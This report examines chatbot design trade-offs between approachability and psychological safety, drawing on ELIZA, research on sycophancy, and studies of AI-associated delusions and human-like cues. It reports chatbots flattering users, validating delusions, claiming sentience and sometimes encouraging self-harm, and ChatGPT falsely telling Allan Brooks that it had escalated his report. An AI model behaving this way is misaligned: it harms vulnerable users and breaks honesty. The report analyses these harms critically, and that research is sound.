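# Balancing chatbot approachability against psychological safety in product design

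## What approachability and psychological safety mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Most current ones run on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on enormous amounts of human writing to predict the next word. Companies offer them as general assistants, tutors and customer-service agents, and also as companion chatbots, which they market mainly as friends, partners or characters. Nearly all of these products greet the user, use the word "I", and produce sympathetic sentences when a user shares bad news. Product teams include much of this on purpose because people find a friendly program easier to use. The same features are partly why some users come to treat a chatbot as a person, depend on it, or get steady agreement from it with something false.

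### The terms

Approachability is how easy and pleasant it is to start talking to a chatbot and to keep talking to it. Most of the trouble comes from making it easy to keep talking. An easy start helps a shy person ask about a rash, but someone in the ninth hour of a conversation about a private revelation, at four in the morning, might be better off with a less engaging chatbot.

In this report, a chatbot is psychologically safe if it does not cause or worsen delusions, dependence or distress in its users. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Management writers use "psychological safety" for an unrelated idea, feeling free to speak up in a team. Here, safety is a property of the product in use, not of any single reply, because a reply that is harmless to most users may harm someone who is becoming ill.

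Warmth is how much a chatbot's wording leads users to infer friendly intent. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with false beliefs or giving unfounded praise. People confuse the two because both are pleasant to read.

Suppose a user writes that she will resign on Friday to sell hand-painted phone cases full time, because she has already sold eleven, all to friends. A sycophantic reply might be: "What a brilliant plan! You clearly have a gift. Trust your instincts." A cold one might be: "Eleven sales to friends do not show demand. Do not resign." And a warm one: "It's easy to see why making things for a living appeals. Friday looks too soon, though. Friends can't tell you whether strangers will buy, and you could find that out over a month or two while you still have a salary. Shall we work out how many you'd need to sell each week?" The warm reply gives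 the same advice as the cold one, on the same grounds. A rough check is to delete the friendly phrases and see whether what remains is true and useful; from the sycophantic reply, nothing remains. (Training is messier than this: in some experiments, researchers who made a model warmer also made it less accurate.)

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Fondness alone is not reliance. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, cites users of voice assistants such as Alexa who felt familiar enough with theirs that they were reluctant to swap it for an equally capable one. Most people feel a similar attachment to a car. It would become reliance if, for example, it led a user to stop calling her sister.

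### Cues belong to the designer, anthropomorphism to the user

A human-like cue is a design choice that imitates a person, such as a name, a face, a voice, small talk or a statement of feeling. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a system, whether or not the designer invited it. Everyday speech ("they made it too anthropomorphic") and some research confuse the two. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them and found that most of the 22 studies it reviewed also define anthropomorphism as something the observer does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives the design side a separate name, "anthropomimesis".

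The distinction matters because each can occur without the other. People attribute minds with very little prompting. Freire and colleagues cite the classic Heider–Simmel animation, in which viewers watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, fear and escape. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and two colleagues found that people applied norms of politeness to computers even though they knew they were computers. Human-like cues can also fail, because they strike some users as uncanny and can make an angry customer angrier.

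How human-like a machine seems also depends on the user's state of mind. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment in which all participants were shown the same vaguely humanoid robot, and those whom the researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw it as markedly more human-like.

A team can delete a cue in the next version, but it can only make an attribution more or less likely and then measure what users believe. The team may never have told anyone the chatbot was a person, but that is little evidence of what users believe.

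Attributing different qualities to a chatbot also leads to different problems. Freire and colleagues discuss a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the behaviour, but it suggests that a team worried about bad advice should look at different cues from a team worried about attachment.

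### ELIZA

The standard demonstration of how little it takes is ELIZA, a program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that replied to sentences a person typed on a typewriter connected to a computer. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scanned the input for listed keywords, each of which could carry a rank, and worked with the highest-ranking one it found. A template split the sentence into pieces around that keyword, and a second rule joined some of the pieces to a stock phrase. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", the template matches "you", any number of words, and then "me", which isolates "hate". The rule then puts "What makes you think I" before "hate" and "you" after it to produce "What makes you think I hate you", and it would do the same with any other verb.

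When the input held no keyword, the program printed an empty phrase, such as "Please go on", or reused earlier material. At the end of the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user had been typing about her father and entered the single word "Bullies". The word matched nothing on the keyword list, so the program reworked a sentence from near the start and asked whether this was connected to her boyfriend having made her come there. The question reads like a therapist's insight.

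ELIZA's rules were in a separate script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum said "are the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

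Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months before she asked to try it. After a few exchanges, she asked him to leave the room. He wrote in 1976 that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By the definition above, this is an overstatement, because nothing in the story shows that she held a false belief. Anyone would want privacy while typing about their life, as they would when writing in a diary.

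The evidence has other weaknesses. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports hand-edited drafts showing that Weizenbaum tidied the published dialogue, and points out that later writers often confuse the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" in it. ELIZA's side of the dialogue is better supported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers ran the recovered code with the 1966 script and reproduced the published conversation except in two places. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) stress that ELIZA was a general platform with several scripts, of which DOCTOR was only one. The user, though, saw only capital letters on paper, from a program with no face, no voice and no understanding of what she had typed.

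Later writers named this pattern the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that the illusion comes from interpretation, the ordinary process by which people assign meaning to whatever they meet, rather than from gullibility. He considers such mistakes common and usually easy to correct. If he is right, a team cannot solve the problem by screening out a few unusual users.

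ELIZA's own blunders did much to correct users' impression that they were talking to someone. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues discuss, hold that this impression fades quickly with ELIZA but not with large language models. Freire and colleagues reply that the models' fluency does not make the impression correct, and may only strengthen the ELIZA effect.

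### How a modern chatbot gets its manner

A modern chatbot's manner comes first from the text developers train it on, not from keyword rules. People wrote most of that text, and it includes what they say about their feelings and their weekends. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of dialogue datasets commonly used for training, in which about a fifth of the dialogues contained statements that would make a machine seem human, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Developers then narrow the chatbot's manner by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. If the examples are patient and plain, the model's replies become more patient and plain.

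Next, human raters compare two or more answers to the same message and mark which they prefer. The developer typically trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. This works for qualities that are hard to write down, such as tone, but it also reinforces whatever else raters like. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so the chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

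The developer also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. A typical line is "Be concise and friendly, and do not claim to have feelings." A team can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, and a company that builds on another company's model may have few other ways to change its behavior. The model does not always follow these instructions.

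The last layer is the interface, which includes the chatbot's name, picture, voice, "typing" dots and notifications. Users respond to these features even though they don't change the model. Together, the layers produce the persona, the stable manner and character that users come to recognise, but they can also work against each other. For example, a system prompt that forbids claims of emotion is less effective if the product reads the answer aloud in a voice that sounds emotional.

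### What friendliness is worth, and to whom

Friendly design can make a chatbot easier to use. Someone who would never open a settings menu can type a question the way they would ask a neighbour. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that it may lower barriers for people intimidated by formal interfaces, and cite studies that link human-like cues to greater satisfaction, trust and willingness to use a product. Willingness to ask matters most when the question is embarrassing. Some of the ethicists they review argue that a chatbot with a caring manner can bring relief and make people more open to seeking care, at hours when no clinician is available.

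Ferrario and colleagues report a 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein, who pooled experiments on text chatbots and found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, which include attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue and the task. Given these results, it is reasonable to expect a small benefit from any particular cue, depending on its type and the task, but not to assume that more cues are better.

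Companies gain return visits, which is not sinister in itself, since people return to things that help them. But a count of return visits doesn't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones, who return more often. Ferrario and colleagues describe how engagement and retention goals give companies an incentive to make chatbots human-like, while users and institutions may bear the harm.

As for the feared costs, the Google DeepMind paper of 2024 was an early attempt at a full map. Akbulut and colleagues traced most near-term harm to two mechanisms, trust and emotional attachment, and from these derived five risks:

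- users disclose private information;
- they become open to manipulation;
- they rely on the system for advice that it gets wrong;
- they feel betrayed when it behaves unlike the friend they took it for;
- they feel guilty about neglecting its supposed needs.

The paper adds three risks for society, which it describes as hypothetical: people may withdraw from one another, lose touch with views unlike their own, and become lonelier. It places sycophancy among the hypothetical risks, mainly as a cause of polarised opinion. None of its eight headings is delusion, which has since come to public attention under the popular label "AI psychosis". Two years later, Freire and colleagues count twenty-one concerns. One of their examples comes from OpenAI's early testing of a voice mode for ChatGPT, when the company noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model.

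Evidence on both sides is thinner than the volume of writing suggests. Only six of the 22 studies in the review by Ferrario and colleagues were empirical. Their synthesis still gives designers a starting point: simple features that smooth the conversation seem tolerable, while the serious concerns are about simulated empathy and roles such as friend, partner or therapist. If that holds up, the trade-off is less severe than it first appears, because much of what makes a chatbot approachable (plain words, patience, no penalty for a silly question) requires no pretence of an inner life. The trade-off is harder to avoid in companion chatbots, where that pretence is most of what the product offers.

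### What a team controls

A team first needs to know which users are at risk and how the harm comes about. After that it has these levers:

- **Human-like cues:** the name, face and voice, and what the chatbot's replies state about its own nature.
- **Tone:** the examples, ratings and instructions that make replies warm without making them agree with everything.
- **Memory and length:** what the product stores about a user, and what happens as a conversation runs on for hours.
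- **Crisis response:** the classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as "shows signs of crisis", and what the user sees once it fires.
- **Audience and product type:** stricter versions for teenagers, and separate rules for companion chatbots.
- **Testing:** which psychological harms the team looks for before release, and with what measures.
- **Release and withdrawal:** what evidence is enough to launch, and how to retire a persona that people have grown attached to.

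## How a friendly conversation can strengthen a delusion, and who is at risk

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which can involve delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) or disordered thought. He reasoned that the conversations feel realistic and that the technology is obscure enough to leave room for paranoia about how it works, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots. This was only a hypothesis at the time. Users and especially their relatives have written to him about the danger ever since, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

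Newspapers took up the subject in 2025, and "AI psychosis" became its popular name. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis, points out that these patients typically have delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis. The "AI" in the name also suggests a cause that nobody has established. Clinicians who want to avoid both problems write "AI-associated delusions", though neither term is an established diagnosis.

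### The loop, step by step

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Mental Health*, gives the fullest account. The team includes psychiatrists who have met such patients in British clinics, as well as employees of Microsoft AI and Google DeepMind. A folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

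*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that begins with a user telling a chatbot that his team did not invite him to lunch yesterday, and that it felt intentional. This is not delusional. Many people who will never need a psychiatrist have odd or suspicious ideas. The paper notes that the clinical seriousness of such an idea depends mostly on how firmly the person holds it and how much it preoccupies and distresses them.

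The chatbot then agrees that something seems off, and may suggest a motive he had not thought of. There is good evidence for this step, since training on raters' preferences encourages chatbots to agree, and they often do so in the chat logs described below.

The user now grows more certain and says more, recalling the manager's tone on Tuesday. The evidence for this step is thinner. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots made people more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair a quarrel, but these were ordinary people with ordinary disagreements. An experiment to settle the matter would have to try to deepen delusions in people prone to them, which would be unethical. Applying the finding to delusions is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

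The model receives the whole conversation as input at every turn, up to some limit, so its next reply builds on everything so far. That input now includes the manager's tone and the model's own earlier remark that something seemed off.

Dohnány and colleagues propose a slower process around this one. As the user becomes attached to the chatbot, he may see less of the friends who would have told him that the team probably just forgot. Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but they may have been lonely to begin with, so the slower process remains a hypothesis, as does the claim that the loop can make a healthy person ill.

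To test whether the loop could occur, the researchers simulated it. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played users with different degrees of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six manners, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. They ran 300 conversations, each starting with the lunch and lasting ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. The chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's in the next (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45). These results show how a language model continues a paranoid dialogue when it writes both parts, whereas a person might have ended the conversation. The researchers acknowledge this limit and describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

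### Allan Brooks, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in his forties who lives near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. As Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* in August 2025, he began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. ChatGPT's replies praised his thoughts on mathematics, then presented them as a new theory, and then as one he could use to break the encryption that protects the internet.

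It went a good deal further than that. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, lists the beliefs that the replies built up over nearly a month: that the fate of the world was in Brooks's hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. They encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about the security holes he had supposedly found. Brooks asked many times whether any of this was real, and the answers reassured him. He got out after describing the theory to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, whose reply put the chance of its being true at close to zero. Gemini had none of the earlier conversation in its input. (When Brooks then tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have escalated the matter inside OpenAI.)

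Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission. It is more than a million words long. Adler scored ChatGPT's messages using classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published earlier in 2025 for studying emotional use of ChatGPT. Each classifier uses a language model to judge whether a message meets a written criterion. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's as showing "unwavering agreement" with the user, and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique.

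The rates are hard to interpret on their own. Adler chose the conversation because it had gone badly wrong, and without the same scores for a few hundred ordinary conversations, we can't tell how unusual 85% is. A classifier may also label a polite "yes, exactly" as unwavering agreement. Even so, OpenAI already had an inexpensive, automatic way to detect a conversation like this one while it was still going on.

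### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 19 such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Brooks, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from AI, helped them find participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

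The team read samples of the logs and listed 53 kinds of message, which they cut to 28 "codes", such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses romantic interest". The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so the team used a Gemini model to score each one from 0 to 10 on every code, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves. The model's labels matched the majority label 78% of the time, though the researchers agreed with one another only moderately well.

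By this method, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Of the chatbots' messages, 21.2% claimed or implied sentience, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that showed some form of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. I would not rely on either, because one of the six codes that count as sycophancy is summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners do too. That code alone matched 36.3% of chatbot messages.

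Attachment and delusion also went together in the logs. Every participant expressed a strong bond with the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may not be the cause, since someone who has settled in for a long chat is more likely both to become affectionate and to keep typing.

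Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts in 82. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth of the suicidal cases. For violence, the paper again gives two figures, 17% in one passage and 33.3% in another. Jared Moore, who led the work, was cautious about cause in Dupré's (2026) *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, saying that the spirals appear to be fed by chatbots, which "at least play a role in" them.

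Mehta and colleagues, an overlapping team, used logs from 19 people to test the loop itself. Their model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. For the user's side, with the average estimates filled in, it reads:

log-odds that the user's next message is delusional = baseline + 1.25 × C + 1.01 × U

C is a running total of the chatbot's past delusional messages, with older messages counting for less, and U is the same total for the user's delusional messages. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A matching equation covers the chatbot's side. The last column below shows how much push had built up, on average, at a given point in the real conversations.

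| Path of influence | Strength of one message | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect is nearly gone a couple of turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts smaller and lasts longer. When the researchers removed this second effect from their statistical model, it fitted the logs much worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbot merely echoes the user. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest cumulative effect, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply. That would explain why a fresh chatbot could help Brooks when the old one could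 not. It also suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that merely stays consistent with its earlier messages will keep a delusion going.

Still, the method shows only that one thing regularly precedes another. If a user is becoming manic over an evening, the mania could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The labels are also noisy. Human raters disagreed with the automatic labeller on about a third of the user messages it called delusional.

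### How many people

The largest estimate comes from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rates still held, that would make:

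- 0.0007 × 1.2 billion = 840,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.0015 × 1.2 billion = 1.8 million people a week with signs of heightened attachment

They may well not hold. OpenAI measured them before it released its current models, which could produce higher or lower rates.

There are other reasons to be careful with the psychosis figure. It includes people whose messages contain certain signs, whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect. Because these signs are so rare, small errors also matter a great deal. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,500 would produce almost the whole 0.07% by itself. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about four million of them would have it whether or not they used ChatGPT.

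Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the clinical notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI among patients with a psychotic disorder, read the matches by hand, and found 28 people whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of all the patients. Østergaard's group had earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Moore and colleagues report that this search found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful, or 0.07%. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because it is a share of psychiatric patients over years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week.

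Both hospital counts are probably too low, because a case appears only if a clinician asked about chatbots, or the patient brought them up, and someone wrote it down. Benefits are probably undercounted for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the Danish records showed a chatbot relieving loneliness in "only" 32 cases, but that is not much lower than the 38 cases of possible harm.

### Whether the chatbot is the cause

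Sceptics can point out that illness often comes before heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A journalist who met him a few months later might have concluded that the chatbot had caused his psychosis. People who are becoming ill often withdraw, sleep badly and look for someone who will take their ideas seriously, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

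*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* also recounts how new technology has appeared in delusions for more than a century. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. Radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. On this view, a man who now believes he has awakened a conscious AI would have had a delusion about his radio in 1950.

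The cases are also a selected group. Moore, Mehta and their colleagues recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many through the Human Line Project. For the largest collection of reports, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 accounts submitted through the same organisation's website, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. They judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these. The three studies agree partly because they draw on the same community.

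The comparison with radio is the weakest of these objections because a radio does not answer. A patient might have believed that the newsreader was speaking to him, but the newsreader never confirmed the belief, asked for details or proposed a plan, as a chatbot can. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, making the episode harder to treat.

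That case shows why the dispute matters less to a product team than to a court. A psychologically safe product should neither cause delusions nor worsen them, and there is much better evidence that chatbots worsen delusions than that they cause them. In Bergson and colleagues' study of 28 patients, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 and to bring on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

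They also found that 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for harmless things like recipes. Early illness may therefore be a particularly vulnerable time, although some of the gap could arise because clinicians take a fuller history from new patients. Those in their first episode had not necessarily been well until then, since 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication.

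Among the accounts that Morrin and colleagues could date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, soon after an April update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks that the update caused the harm, because the Human Line Project opened its submission form in August 2025, when recent events were fresh in people's memories, newspapers were covering the subject and more people were using chatbots every month.

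In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (October 2026) reported on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and suicidal acts. The headline was that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research, so its evidence about cause can be no stronger than that of the studies it cites. The paper also lists possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

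On current evidence, chatbots very probably make some existing or emerging delusions worse. It is not known whether they can cause a delusion in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Brooks's case suggests they can, but one case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Who is at risk

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that harm arises when a vulnerable user, a risky pattern of use and a chatbot's own failings, such as sycophancy, coincide. Two risk factors have reasonable support:

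- **Psychotic or bipolar illness, especially in its early stages.** The American and Danish hospital records both point this way. Among the people who reported their own cases to the Human Line Project, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis of some kind. The rate for the whole sample is only 32%, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses.
- **Long, intensive use.** It recurs in nearly every collection of cases, though it may be a symptom as well as a cause. It is not a requirement either. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases from the media, in some of which the harm came within 48 hours.

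The others are suspected, on the strength of case reports or theory:

- **Isolation.** It appears in 57% of the Human Line Project accounts, as a consequence of chatbot use at least as often as a condition that preceded it.
- **Lost sleep and drug use.** Both can set off mania without any chatbot.
- **Taking the chatbot for a conscious being.** This was the most common theme among the accounts with delusions, at 46%. It may be part of the delusion and not a step towards it.
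- **Social anxiety, insecure attachment and autistic traits.** Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with these traits may find a companion who never rejects them especially attractive, or may be readier to see a machine as human. This is mostly inference from research on other subjects.
- **Youth.** In the 36 media cases, severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, but newspapers are also more likely to report the death of a teenager.
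- **Anxiety and depression.** Andreia Sofia Teixeira, a network scientist quoted by Northeastern University's *AI-human relationships are real and come with real consequences, researchers find*, counts people with these conditions among the vulnerable, because they particularly need other people's perspectives to interrupt a spiral.

Being male is probably not a risk factor. Men made up 68% of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbots, but 88% of those who had used chatbots without harm.

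A company usually cannot see a user's diagnosis, and Brooks had none, but it can see how long and how late a person types. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on assessing chatbot safety over time, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may come before an obvious crisis. The first two show up in the time stamps, although a night-shift worker with a long project would produce much the same pattern.

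## Choosing human-like cues and what the chatbot says about itself

A company can rarely tell which users are becoming ill, so the name, tone and voice it chooses for a chatbot reach them along with everyone else. Many teams make these choices with little guidance. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and writers. The workers had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. They could name many hazards, but they lacked policies and relied on what they knew from their own jobs. According to the researchers, the industry had no accepted standards for building human-like features or managing their risks.

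The groups met in October and November 2023, and only four of the 30 participants worked on training models, so the study is weak evidence of what specialists at the large AI companies know today. It is better evidence about ordinary product teams, which pay to use another company's model and have to decide whether to give the chatbot a human name.

### A test in ten countries

Some of the missing evidence comes from Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They ran two experiments with 3,500 people in total. (Three of the four authors work for Google, and the other did the work there.)

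In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language with a GPT-4o chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot never to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, almost 68% of participants rated it as human-like and 75% rated it as conscious.

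The questionnaire probably inflated those ratings. When the researchers asked people to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). These percentages are rough, because a Gemini model did the counting and the human coders who checked it often disagreed with each other.

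When asked what they would like next time, 76.2% of participants chose a more human-like system. Companies can fairly cite this as evidence of demand, but participants stated this preference after four minutes of chat rather than choosing between two products they had used over time.

The second experiment randomly gave 2,400 people in six of the countries one of four versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in two ways:

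- **Appearance.** The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral, uniform delivery. The human-like one had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal wording, emoji in its messages, and replies of varying length and speed.
- **Sociability.** The low version kept to facts and the task. The high one expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

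Combining them in a "two-by-two" design let the researchers estimate the effect of each. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the human-like appearance alone raised ratings by 0.20, high sociability alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. So the effects added up, and together they raised ratings by only about a tenth of the scale. None of this changed how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

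People who got both sets of cues sent more messages than people who got neither, by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.25). This means a random person from the human-like group would send more messages than a random person from the machine-like group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But each chat lasted five minutes at most, so the result reflects how quickly people sent messages and can't show whether they would have kept chatting for longer. The more human-like chatbot also wrote longer replies, without any instruction to, and these may have drawn longer answers.

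The researchers measured trust with a game. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the AI decided how much to return, so someone who sent 40 and got 60 back would finish with 120. People sent nearly identical amounts to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2. However, the participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so sending it money was more like betting on an opponent than taking a chatbot's advice about a rash.

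The averages also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like appearance but a factual manner reduced all three. The researchers suggest that familiarity with human-like machines may make Japanese users quicker to notice inauthenticity.

That explanation may be unnecessary. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the country analysis compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, for 108 comparisons in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance alone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory. A company launching in Japan should treat them as a reason to test there rather than as a finding about Japanese users.

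### Why four minutes about food is not enough

GPT-4o was also the most common identifiable model in the 19 chat logs of delusional users described earlier. Those logs differ from this experiment largely because of factors other than the model.

Allan Brooks's beliefs built up over weeks, and a chatbot has little to confirm in a chat about noodles. The experiment also did not test the riskiest cue, claiming to have feelings, because the chatbot could not do so. In the logs, chatbots claimed or implied sentience in about a fifth of their messages.

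OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than two of the 2,400 people in the second experiment would have shown such signs, too few for an average to reveal how the cues affected them. The researchers also excluded about a third of respondents, mostly for failing attention checks, which people who are distressed or not sleeping may be more likely to fail.

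Lonely people are more common, but the experiment did not examine them separately either. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why users respond differently to chatbots, summarises research in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more, felt more connected to them and trusted them more. The experiment's finding of no average effect on trust is therefore reassuring for a recipe assistant, but almost irrelevant to a product that lonely people use at night.

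### The cues compared

Few experiments change one cue at a time, so the ratings in the last column are mostly low.

| Cue | Help with ease of use | Suspected risk | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and avatar | Users know what to call the product and which messages came from it | Users expect a person's judgement | Fair: a photo has a small effect on perceived humanness, a name almost none |
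| Typing delay | Can make the pace feel natural | Users infer that someone is thinking | Weak: users notice speed, but few studies isolate it |
| Informal wording and emoji | Replies read less like a form | Users scrutinise friendly advice less | Fair for perceived humanness, weak for trust |
| Small talk | Eases a nervous user in | Users stay for company, not for the task | Weak: experiments test it together with other cues |
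| Expressed empathy | Makes it easier to raise painful subjects | Attachment | Fair: a study over several weeks found more attachment |
| Voice | Helps people who cannot easily read or type | Stronger attachment | Mixed |
| The word "I" | Keeps sentences short and natural | Users infer a self that decides and takes responsibility | Mostly expert opinion |
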